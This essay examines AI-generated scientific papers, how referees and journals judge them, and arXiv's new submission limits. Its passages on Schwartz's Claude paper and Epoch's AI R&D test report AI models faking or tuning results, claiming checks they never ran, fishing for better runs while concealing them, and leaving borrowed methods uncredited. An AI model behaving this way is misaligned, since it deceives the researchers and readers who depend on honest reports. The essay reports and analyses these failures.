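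The team tested the system on a workshop at ICLR 2025 that collects negative results in deep learning. With the organisers' consent, they gave the system the workshop's theme, picked the most promising output at each stage, and submitted three papers without editing them. Referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two were not good enough to be accepted. As planned, the team withdrew the successful paper because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for disclosing such work.

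In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), Sakana AI announced the first peer-reviewed publication written entirely by a model, though the workshop never published the paper. The result is more modest than the title implies, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and would have accepted about two of three papers of ordinary quality. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

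People also did more of the work than "fully AI-generated" suggests. Lu and colleagues rightly argue that without human filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, but among many others and at greater cost. Somebody would still have had to find the three worth submitting, and recognising which results are worth pursuing is a large part of a researcher's job.

In October 2026, Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University removed some of that help in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. He had a coding agent choose its own question, run the study on a laptop and write the paper. A model from a different company then reran the study from its records, and the agent revised the text. Fujimura reported all five runs, and each produced a complete paper. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. Fujimura still influenced the topics. Over 13 development runs,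 he found that changing the one or two sentences that set the research area greatly changed what the agent chose to study, and he settled on new technologies applied to social problems as the area.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author, which journals forbid, and allowed people as co-authors. Its organisers, mostly at Stanford, argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing norms give researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did.

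Instead of writing a free-form statement, authors graded the AI's share of four stages: hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. The grades ran from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). The grades are more informative than most disclosure statements that journals ask for, because readers can see which stages people left mostly to the AI. But they record only who did the work, so a person may or may not have carefully checked a paper graded D throughout.

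Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each of those, human experts then read the best 79 without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors had graded 23.3% of the submissions D at every stage, but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. This means about one in eight of the all-AI papers were accepted, compared with one in five of the others. The organisers see this as a sign that better work had more human involvement. They may be right, but the difference rests on about seven accepted papers and could be chance. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were about as common among the accepted papers (55.3%) as among all submissions (56.7%).

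The references were poor. An automated search found suspicious references in 142 of the 253 papers. Some of these were probably false alarms, but authors also complained about the references, and one wrote that a high proportion were invented or only loosely relevant.

Human experts liked some of the papers. An economics professor called a simulation of job markets really interesting and its results well supported. Reviewers found others technically correct but uncreative. The AI reviewers did not reliably tell the better papers from the weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable experiments. One participant told Science News that "you have to be really careful when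 working with AI" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025).

### The Schwartz and Claude paper

*Vibe Physics*, an essay by the Harvard particle physicist Matthew Schwartz on the website of Claude's maker Anthropic, describes how, in the last two weeks of December 2025, he got Claude Opus 4.5 to repair a prediction about particle collisions. When electrons and positrons collide, debris sprays out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray. The prediction needed repair at one value of that number, known as the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations break down and give nonsense. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check every step.

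He allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on those done by GPT and Gemini. A single prompt asking for the whole paper failed with every leading model, so he had three models draft a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks. After three days he had 20 pages with equations, plots and references.

The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when he read it. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for mistakes. When Schwartz asked for a band showing the uncertainty in one plot's prediction, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The formula the rest of the paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed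 this error at first and needed hours to be sure of it. Claude then corrected the formula after a single prompt.

Schwartz took Claude through the standard cross-checks of his field, one by one, and had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms. Getting the results right took about a week. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI.

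Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author. arXiv forbids this on the grounds that a model cannot take responsibility, which he calls a good point. Instead he added a statement to *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026). It says that Schwartz "conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants, and validated the calculations". It credits Claude, "an AI research assistant developed by Anthropic", with all the calculations, the simulations, the figures and "manuscript preparation". In the statement, Schwartz takes full responsibility for the paper's science and integrity.

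Schwartz's essay describes this statement as part of his acknowledgments, but in the paper it has its own heading, "Author Contributions", although Claude is not an author. The statement is good in most respects, since readers learn who did what and whom to ask, but it isn't quite accurate. According to the essay, GPT solved the hardest integral, which was part of a calculation that the statement credits to Claude. The acknowledgments thank GPT and Gemini only in general terms. The invented uncertainty band and the wrong formula are also mentioned only in the essay, which contains much of what would go in the methods section that Huiberts wants papers to have.

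Schwartz reports a flood of emails and invitations, and says that colleagues are using the result and preparing to compare it with experimental data. The blog post *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) refers to a "big recent splash" and repeats his comparison of Claude to a second-year graduate student who never tires but needs close checking. Most of the evidence for Schwartz's success comes from Schwartz himself, and he published the essay with the company that sells the model, though an advertisement would probably not have included so many of the model's failures.

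In another physics result from early 2026, the model contributed a larger share of the ideas. Anthropic (2026) describes the result in a roundup, although the model belonged to its competitor OpenAI. Physicists had worked out by hand some formulas for how small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other. The formulas became unmanageable as the number of gluons grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed one short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived and proved the formula in about 12 hours. The formula also passed an analytic check against a known relation that builds each case from smaller ones. The physicists had chosen the problem and supplied the first cases.

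### Two tests of quality

An accepted paper is weak evidence of what a system can do. The company Intology got a paper by its research system, Zochi, into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and answer the referees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that generating papers costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Referees are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

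Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed a different test. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, gave each question to an AI agent, and had original authors grade the agents' work. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments.

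The models did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, and produced complete manuscripts. The graders found the models' first ideas sensible and close to their own, but one paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had given up on their good ideas too early, and neither spent half of its budget. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to detect changed data, found that each failed on a small test, and concluded that no such method could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this proof by example. An AI reviewer in the set-up repeatedly rejected the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the same findings.

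The writing was bad too, even after Kirgis and colleagues asked for a more readable version. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper on personas, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he couldn't tell what the agent had done. But the agents did not mislead anyone about their results. They dropped claims that had failed and supplied code that reproduced every number. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

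The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Correcting for these factors would probably not turn scores of 1 and 2 into acceptances, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The agents could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, so they had to write a paper even when an honest researcher might not have written one.

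In October, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to invent a new way of training models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test compared their results with those of a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

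When their ideas didn't work, Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Choosing the best of several runs makes even a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Both models also described their mechanisms as new, although their reasoning showed that they had built on existing work.

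The published method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without naming it in the paper. A researcher who signed that paper would have denied credit to the people who invented the method. Mathematicians complained that some of OpenAI's proofs denied credit in the same way.

The agents may have been candid in one test and misleading in the other because the tasks differed. Epoch's agents had to raise a score, which can rise by luck, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had an open question and no single number to inflate. This is only a plausible guess, since the models and instructions also differed.

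### Why a proof changes the picture

In mathematics, by contrast, the text is often the weakest part of a model's work. Models have proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the Riemann proof came without a readable account of the whole argument, and one of OpenAI's ten August papers left out the source of its central argument. When there is a formal proof, though, readers don't need good prose to know that the theorem is true.

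If a system produces a hundred papers and two are good, the other 98 do no harm as long as someone can reliably find the good ones. Lu and colleagues measured how often an AI reviewer disagreed with a conference's decisions on papers from 2025, and compared that with how often two human committees had disagreed with each other at NeurIPS.

| Who judges | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
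|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer | 52% | 17% |

At those rates, the human reviewers would accept about one of the two good papers and 17 bad ones. The AI reviewer would probably accept both good papers, but also about 51 bad ones. The rates reflect disagreements between judges rather than errors against a known truth, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Lean, by contrast, would reject every incorrect proof, whether there were a hundred attempts or a thousand.

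The check also doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the paper. Claude repeatedly told Schwartz that it had verified results when it had not. With a formal proof, anyone can run the file to find out whether the proof is complete, whatever the model told its user.

An agent whose experiments fail can usually still write a paper about the failure. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper reported a negative result, and so did both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. A negative result can be valuable, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that something is impossible. In mathematics, an agent that tries six approaches to a theorem and fails has no theorem to report, and it cannot claim that the theorem is false without proving that too.

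Code that anyone can rerun gives experimental science only part of this protection. The agents in that test supplied a script that reproduced all their results, but the graders rejected the papers because the results did not support the conclusions. Rerunning code can confirm what a calculation produces, but not that the data were suitable or the experiment was a fair test.

Theoretical physics lies somewhere in between. The gluon formula had to agree with a relation that physicists already trusted. Schwartz could compare part of his result with a 1997 calculation and with computer simulations. But agreement counts as evidence only if nobody adjusted the result to get it, and Claude had made such adjustments in the early drafts.

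### Three kinds of AI-written paper

"AI wrote this paper" can describe three quite different things.

When a model drafts a report of sound human research, the people who did the research know enough to catch a sentence that overstates the findings. Schwartz now uses models in all his research but writes his papers himself again, because he enjoys it and it helps him think.

A model-generated report of a checked result can be just as reliable, but only as far as the check went. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the known relation supports the gluon formula. For the C-parameter, readers depend mainly on Schwartz, who steered the work so closely that his paper barely counts as model-generated. None of these checks covers everything a model might write about the result, such as why the problem is hard or who had the idea first.

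A model-generated report that no one has checked gives a reader almost nothing to rely on, however careful it sounds. This was true of Epoch's write-ups until researchers went through them, and probably of many Agents4Science submissions with invented references. It is also true of papers that people submit without reading them. A check by a second model, like the one in Fujimura's system, is better than no check, but Schwartz's experience with three models that all missed the same terms suggests it is only slightly better.

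Readers cannot tell by looking whether the results in a model-written paper have been checked. Schwartz's final plot, which he had checked, looks similar to the one Claude had faked. The disclosure "AI wrote this paper" doesn't show whether results were checked either, and if referees react to it as Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers did, it may hurt a paper with a checked result as much as one without. Authors should therefore state who or what checked each main result in a model-written paper, and which results nobody has checked.

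## Whether polished writing still signals good work

Schwartz could tell his final plot from the one Claude had faked because he had checked the calculation behind it. Most readers haven't checked anything when they first open a paper, so they judge it partly by how it looks. Fluent sentences, a standard structure and tidy figures have long counted in a paper's favour, although none of them makes a result correct or important. Many researchers now worry that language models have made such polish worthless as evidence of good work.

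### The argument from cheap polish

You, Cao and Gurevych (2025), in *Scholarly Communication as an Engineering Discipline*, set out the worry in economic terms. It has four steps:

1. Polish used to take effort.
2. Researchers who put effort into the writing had usually put effort into the research.
3. Models produce polish with almost no effort.
4. So polish is now weak evidence about the research, and readers who still trust it overrate weak papers.

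In a hypothetical example, a conference receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are strong. Before language models, 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones are polished. Afterwards, 95% of the strong papers and 90% of the weak ones are polished.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and polished | 240 | 285 |
| Weak and polished | 140 | 630 |
| Chance that a polished paper is strong | 63% | 31% |
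| Chance that an unpolished paper is strong | 10% | 18% |

A polished paper is now hardly more likely to be strong than one picked at random, which has a 30% chance. A referee who still trusted polish as much as before would expect about 580 of the 915 polished papers to be strong, about twice the actual number. Referees also save less time by setting aside unpolished papers. They could once set aside 620, missing 60 strong ones, but now they can set aside only 85.

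The example also shows that the first step is slightly misstated. Polish was informative because strong papers were polished four times as often as weak ones, and the effort it took mattered only because it kept that gap open. If polishing had taken a month but every author had done it, it would not have helped referees tell strong papers from weak ones. The gap would reverse if strong authors went on writing as before while 95% of weak papers became polished. A polished paper would then be strong only 27% of the time, and a sensible referee would count fluent prose slightly against it.

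### How much polish ever told readers

Even before chatbots, some researchers could produce polished papers with less work because they were native English speakers or could pay an editor. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, describe an experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross in which economists judged working papers with and without language editing. They rated the edited versions higher and were more willing to recommend them for a conference, although the research was the same. Paying for editing could therefore improve a paper's rating. Bichler and Gopal caution that editing can also make a contribution easier to see, so the economists may have been responding to more than the polish.

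Papers that look like research but have no content also predate language models. In 2005 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that writes computer science papers by filling grammatical templates with random jargon and adding graphs and citations. Its makers wanted the papers to be amusing rather than coherent. A conference accepted one of them, "Rooter", that year without review. In 2008 another conference accepted a SCIgen paper, and its reviewer praised the authors for being able to "clearly identify important features" of something the program had made up. By 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE had withdrawn more than 120 such papers, many apparently bought by academics who wanted longer publication lists.

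SCIgen's nonsense papers fooled only people who weren't reading them. The computing writer Stan Kelly-Bootle noticed that many sentences in one of them, "Rooter", were plausible individually, and that readers might blame their own ignorance when the whole made no sense. But a specialist would recognize it as nonsense within a paragraph. A language model can write a paper that stays coherent for many pages, so a specialist has to read much further to find out that it has no substance.

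Referees who read the papers give polish some weight, though less than content. ICLR reviewers mark soundness, presentation and contribution separately and also give an overall rating. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that the overall rating correlated most strongly with contribution, then soundness. Bichler and Gopal analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026, comparing reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, an extra point for presentation was associated with a rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, 37% to 41% of the increase associated with an extra point for contribution. This probably overstates the effect of polish itself, since reviewers who like a paper tend to give it higher marks for everything.

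So polished writing was a real but modest signal of good work, and it partly reflected who had money or good English. Losing it can still matter, because referees used it on thousands of papers.

### One formula, two verdicts

The largest study of how language models affected polished writing as a signal of good work is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN up to June 2024, and ran a detector on the abstracts to find papers a model had probably helped write. They then measured how complex the writing was and checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

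More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI use, but with a worse chance in papers with such signs. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal on all three preprint servers, and for other features of the writing, such as promotional language. They also found it in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where they could use referees' scores instead of publication.

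Their measure of complexity is the Flesch Reading Ease score turned upside down. The score is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Kusumegi and colleagues treat complex writing as a traditional sign of quality, because careful scientists often need precise, technical language. Prose with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. They would count prose with 25 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word, which scores about 12, as more complex.

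Editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, used the same score and reached the opposite conclusion. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026. Average readability was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier, which they call a decline in writing quality. Heavily AI-written abstracts were the hardest to read. They used more jargon and more abstract nouns like "operationalization", but they also hedged less, used less passive voice and gave more specific details.

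The two teams agree that models use longer words and longer sentences, which look scholarly and are tiring to read. But neither team measured polish as a referee would see it, because nobody has a formula for whether a paper is well organised. The reversal could also arise without any change in how referees think. Among papers with signs of model use, the most complex prose may come from authors who accepted the model's wording without revising it, and they may not have checked their results either.

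Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that their design doesn't show that models caused anything, that the detector saw only abstracts, and that it would miss heavily edited text. The data also end before the current generation of models. Using preprints is another limit. *Science or Slop?* (2026) sampled ICLR 2026 papers and found that the submissions with the most AI text were mostly rejected and rarely on arXiv, so studies of preprints miss many of the worst cases.

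If the reversal is real, it gives an unexpected reason for disclosure. Dense writing would be a weak sign of good work in a paper that people wrote but of poor work in one that a model wrote, so a referee who doesn't know which kind of paper it is can't use it to judge the work.

In March 2026, programming languages researchers debated on their mailing list whether reviewers need to know when a model helped with a paper. Fonseca (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, thought that knowing should make no difference to anyone's review. He also pointed out that models can make papers more reliable by letting authors produce machine-checked proofs in reasonable time. Another contributor to the discussion replied that models and people make quite different mistakes, so knowing the source helps referees, who can't check everything, decide where to look. Fonseca's view is right for papers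 whose proofs Lean has accepted, but many more papers still depend on a referee's attention, and the reply is right about those.

### Whether referees are fooled

Papers with a lot of AI text don't do well in review, which suggests that readers don't overrate polished weak papers. Gartenberg and colleagues used the detector Pangram to estimate the share of AI writing in the abstract of each submission their journal had received since ChatGPT's release, then sorted the submissions by that share.

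| AI share of abstract | Submissions | Rejected by an editor without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use made no clear difference, since the gap between 11.9% and 13.1% could easily be chance. Most of the disadvantage for heavily AI-written papers arose when editors decided whether to send them to referees. Among papers that went to referees and had received a decision, 15% of the most AI-heavy group got an invitation to revise, compared with 23% of the least AI-heavy group. That gap is much smaller, though it rests on only 98 papers in the AI-heavy group.

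Machine learning conferences show a similar pattern. Emi (2025), whose company sells the detector used, scanned the roughly 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* and found that review scores fell as the share of AI text rose. With a different detector, *MELD* (2026) found that ICLR's acceptance rate was about the same for all papers except the tenth whose abstracts looked most AI-written. That tenth had an acceptance rate of 34.8% in 2024 and 39.2% in 2025, compared with about 40% and about 43% for the rest. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) likewise found that abstracts of papers that NeurIPS and ICLR did not accept scored as more AI-like than those of accepted papers, and that their scores were rising faster.

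Reviewers who knew they were reading AI-generated papers were no more impressed. In *FARS* (2026), a test of a fully automated research system, 55 people wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers the system produced. Only 17.7% of the reviews gave a rating of 6 or more, which ICLR treats as worth accepting, and scores for soundness and contribution were low.

These results don't rule out that polish helps weak papers. Bichler and Gopal point out that heavily AI-written submissions may differ in substance from others, so their high rejection rate doesn't show how editors respond to the prose. If the 473 papers in the bottom row of the table were so poor that editors would have rejected 85% of them in clumsy English, then a rejection rate of 69.6% would mean that the model's prose had saved about 15% of them from rejection. No one knows what the rate would have been without that prose. Gartenberg and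 colleagues also compared submissions by the same author with more and less AI text, and the effect of AI on decisions was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the difference in rejection rates mainly reflected which authors used AI heavily, although few authors may have submitted enough papers for the comparison to detect much.

A fair test would hold the research constant and change only the writing, as the language-editing experiment did. Bichler and Gopal propose a test in which versions of a paper differ in surface polish, and someone independently confirms that the claims, evidence and ease of understanding stay the same. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that polish misleads referees is limited to the ICLR marks and individual stories.

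Some evidence suggests that text alone is a poor guide to errors. Bichler and Gopal summarise a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. The agents also founded a journal, whose referees saw only the text of each paper. Those referees objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also to 10 of 16 corrected versions. With so few papers, this is indistinguishable from guessing.

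Careful screening also takes a lot of work. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the rise to AI-assisted writing. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and roughly doubled its active senior editors to 60, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Referees may also leave the reviewing to AI. Emi found that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, and that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores.

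*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that ICLR reviewed eight times as many papers for 2027 as for 2023, and that referees' first ratings separated good papers from bad ones less well. Disagreement between referees of the same paper stayed about the same up to 2025. But fewer papers got clearly high ratings, and more landed close to the cutoff, where ordinary disagreement can decide the outcome. The invented conference would look roughly like this from outside, with strong and weak papers harder to tell apart at first sight. But a field that grows eightfold also brings in many middling papers for ordinary reasons, so polish need not be the cause.

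### SODA 2027

Kretschmer saw how easily produced polish can affect proofs while serving on SODA 2027's programme committee. The deadline coincided with the public release of GPT-5.6, and submissions were about 50% higher than expected. He judged at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile to be low-quality and AI-heavy. A 50% increase would make about a third of a typical pile surplus, or 14 papers in 42. That is close to 12, which fits his suggestion that AI-written papers might explain the increase.

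Half of the 12 were so obviously bad that he didn't send them to outside experts. The other six were harder to spot. One got positive scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA, like most conferences in theoretical computer science, promises to read only the first ten pages and leaves the rest to the committee's discretion.

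In another case, the authors confirmed in their reply to the referees that they had never read their submission, which a model had generated entirely. They were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system further.

This account comes from one committee member, who classified the papers himself. SODA's submissions were anonymous, so he doesn't know who sent them, though he suspects a mixture of cranks, irresponsible researchers and AI companies. His 42 papers may not be typical of the conference, but other organisers have found similar proportions. NeurIPS reported that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, got the maximum score from the AI detector Pangram. That score means Pangram found AI text in every part of the paper. It doesn't mean a model wrote every word,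 and it doesn't measure quality.

The experts who praised the empty paper judged the whole by its opening, a reasonable inference that no longer works. A person who writes a clear introduction to an algorithm, explaining why the obvious approach fails and what replaces it, nearly always has some kind of proof, because the explanation is hard to write without one. A model can write the introduction first and fill the later pages with anything. The polish therefore did less harm than the page limit, which made sense only when the first ten pages were good evidence about the next thirty.

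### What cheap polish does to authors

Readers can adjust to a worse signal, but authors respond too, and Bichler and Gopal's main result is about authors. In their model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, and referees reward both. Bichler and Gopal ask whether a journal gets authors to do more substantive work than a platform that only checks papers for errors.

In the simplest version, whether a journal improves research depends on three quantities. Let *t* be how much referees reward a unit of presentation compared with a unit of substance, κ how quickly presentation gets harder as an author does more of it, and ρ how much work on one makes work on the other harder. The journal's reward for substance draws effort towards research in proportion to κ, and its reward for presentation draws effort away in proportion to ρ*t*. The journal therefore improves research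 only if *t* is less than κ/ρ.

With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and almost no referee would draw authors away from research. If models cut κ to 0.03, the limit falls to 0.3. Referees who reward presentation 0.4 times as much as substance would then draw authors away from research, although they didn't before and haven't changed their habits. The figure of 0.4 is similar to the ratio of the marks at ICLR, but it is only an illustration, since Bichler and Gopal warn that those marks don't measure *t*.

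The result depends heavily on ρ staying the same. Polish competes with research mainly because both take an author's time. An author who has a model do the writing saves that time, so ρ should fall too, and if it falls as fast as κ, the limit doesn't change. Bichler and Gopal treat this as a separate case. Whether authors spend the saved time on better research or on a second paper depends as much on their employers as on referees.

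Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who started using models posted more preprints than similar authors who didn't, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that had published more in listed journals after a ranking based on such publications began in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, those schools increased their AI-assisted submissions more than similar schools that hadn't responded to the ranking. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the schools' incentives is noisy, but their finding suggests that people under pressure to publish more have used models to do so.

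### What authors and readers gain

Polish was an unfair signal of good work even before models, as the invented conference shows. Suppose 100 of its 300 strong papers come from authors who write in a second language and 200 from fluent writers. If half of the first group and 95% of the second are polished, that gives 50 + 190 = 240 polished papers, as before. A referee who sets aside unpolished work then misses half of the strong papers by second-language authors but only 5% of those by fluent writers. The models that ruined the signal also remove this bias once they bring both groups to 95%.

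The gains in output also suggest that writing in English had been holding many authors back. Kusumegi and colleagues, who guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions, found that preprints on bioRxiv rose 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On arXiv the increases were 38% and 24%.

Posting more papers doesn't mean getting a fairer hearing, though. At *Organization Science*, submissions from teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were rejected without review at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than those from other teams, after adjusting for readability and AI use. Heavier AI use did not narrow the gap. Much of it may be due to topic, methods and theoretical framing, which correcting the grammar doesn't change. It is also impossible to tell from the journal's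 data whether an author had a model correct a finished draft or write the paper. The fairness argument is for allowing corrections to a draft, and papers with that kind of help are probably mostly in the lightly assisted groups, which did no worse than anyone else.

Referees who can no longer judge a paper by its polish might also start judging it by who wrote it, which is less fair. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. A doctoral student at an unknown university could once show seriousness by writing a well-written paper. If fluent prose no longer counts and a famous affiliation does, that student is worse off, whatever their native language. Hiding authors' names from referees, as SODA does, prevents this during refereeing but not when readers choose what to open on arXiv.

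Clear writing is also still useful when it no longer signals good work. A referee who understands a theorem's statement on first reading has more time for the proof. You et al. want machines to handle the prose while authors sign a separate record of their claims, their evidence and how uncertain they are. They cite the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory, which implies that a text generated only from such a record can't contain more information about the world than the record does. The inequality is correct, but this argument assumes a reader with unlimited time. A good explanation can help a tired referee with 42 papers find a flaw in the record that they would otherwise miss.

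Once polish stops signalling good work, referees also have to go back to judging the content, as they should have all along. Ghildiyal, Machado and Dyke predict that readers will stop asking "Is this well-written?" and start asking "Is this real?" Ghildiyal works for a company that sells manuscript screening, so he stands to gain if they do. Mathematicians are better placed than most to answer the second question. A formal proof is a far better signal than polish. It is informative even when it takes little effort to produce, because nobody can produce one for a false theorem.

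Neither polished prose nor a proof checker can show whether a result is important. In the experiment with 936 agents, judges who didn't know which studies were which rated the agents' work higher than recent human preprints for rigour, but lower for novelty and significance. A mathematics journal could soon receive similar papers that are correct and readable but not worth publishing. Estimates by Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) suggest that mathematicians were slower than computer scientists to use models in their writing, with model-modified content reaching at most 9% in mathematics by September 2024, compared with up to 22% in computer science. A referee for such a journal will need to know the subject well enough to say why a true theorem matters.

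## How referees, journals and archives are changing their judgment

People who know a subject that well are scarce, and their number doesn't rise when submissions do. Meanwhile, writing a paper can take less than a minute. Raphael Wimmer, a human–computer interaction researcher, used the AI tool Prism to write up an experiment he had never done, and it took him 54 seconds, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. *Nature* covered the case in February 2026. A referee would need hours to find out that the experiment never happened, and might not find out at all.

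### Twice the papers, the same referees

Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference, had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Suppose every paper gets three reports and each report takes five hours.

| | Papers | Reports | Hours in total | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24,000 | 72,000 | 360,000 | 21 |
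| Submissions double | 48,000 | 144,000 | 720,000 | 42 |

If reviewers gave the conference no more time than before, each report would get two and a half hours unless the conference found 17,000 more reviewers. New authors often can't do the extra reviewing. The programme chairs of ICLR point out that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and newcomers may not recognise common mistakes in an experiment or know whether a finding is new. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer.

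In mathematics a full report can take a week or more, so total reviewing time depends mostly on how many weak papers reach a referee. If a journal gets 200 papers a year, an editor spends an hour on each, and 80 go to a referee who spends 40 hours on each, the total is 3,400 hours. If 200 model-generated papers also arrive and the editor recognises all of them, the total rises by 200 hours, or 6%. If 50 of them get past the editor, referees also spend 2,000 hours on them, and the total rises by 65%. Papers like the one at SODA 2027, whose polished opening hid empty proofs, make the second case more likely.

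### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv felt the strain early because so many papers pass through it. Its moderators are volunteers. They don't referee papers, but they check that each one is in scope and meets basic scholarly standards.

| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | 42,152 |

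Submissions to arXiv doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. Those made in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, each person may submit only two papers per calendar month and have three in progress at once. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), describes the limits as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few people who far exceeded it, but now nobody knows what rate is reasonable.

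The two slots are the total across all subjects. According to 闻乐, a rejected paper still uses a slot because it has taken a moderator's time, but a paper does not use one if its author deletes it before arXiv announces it. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

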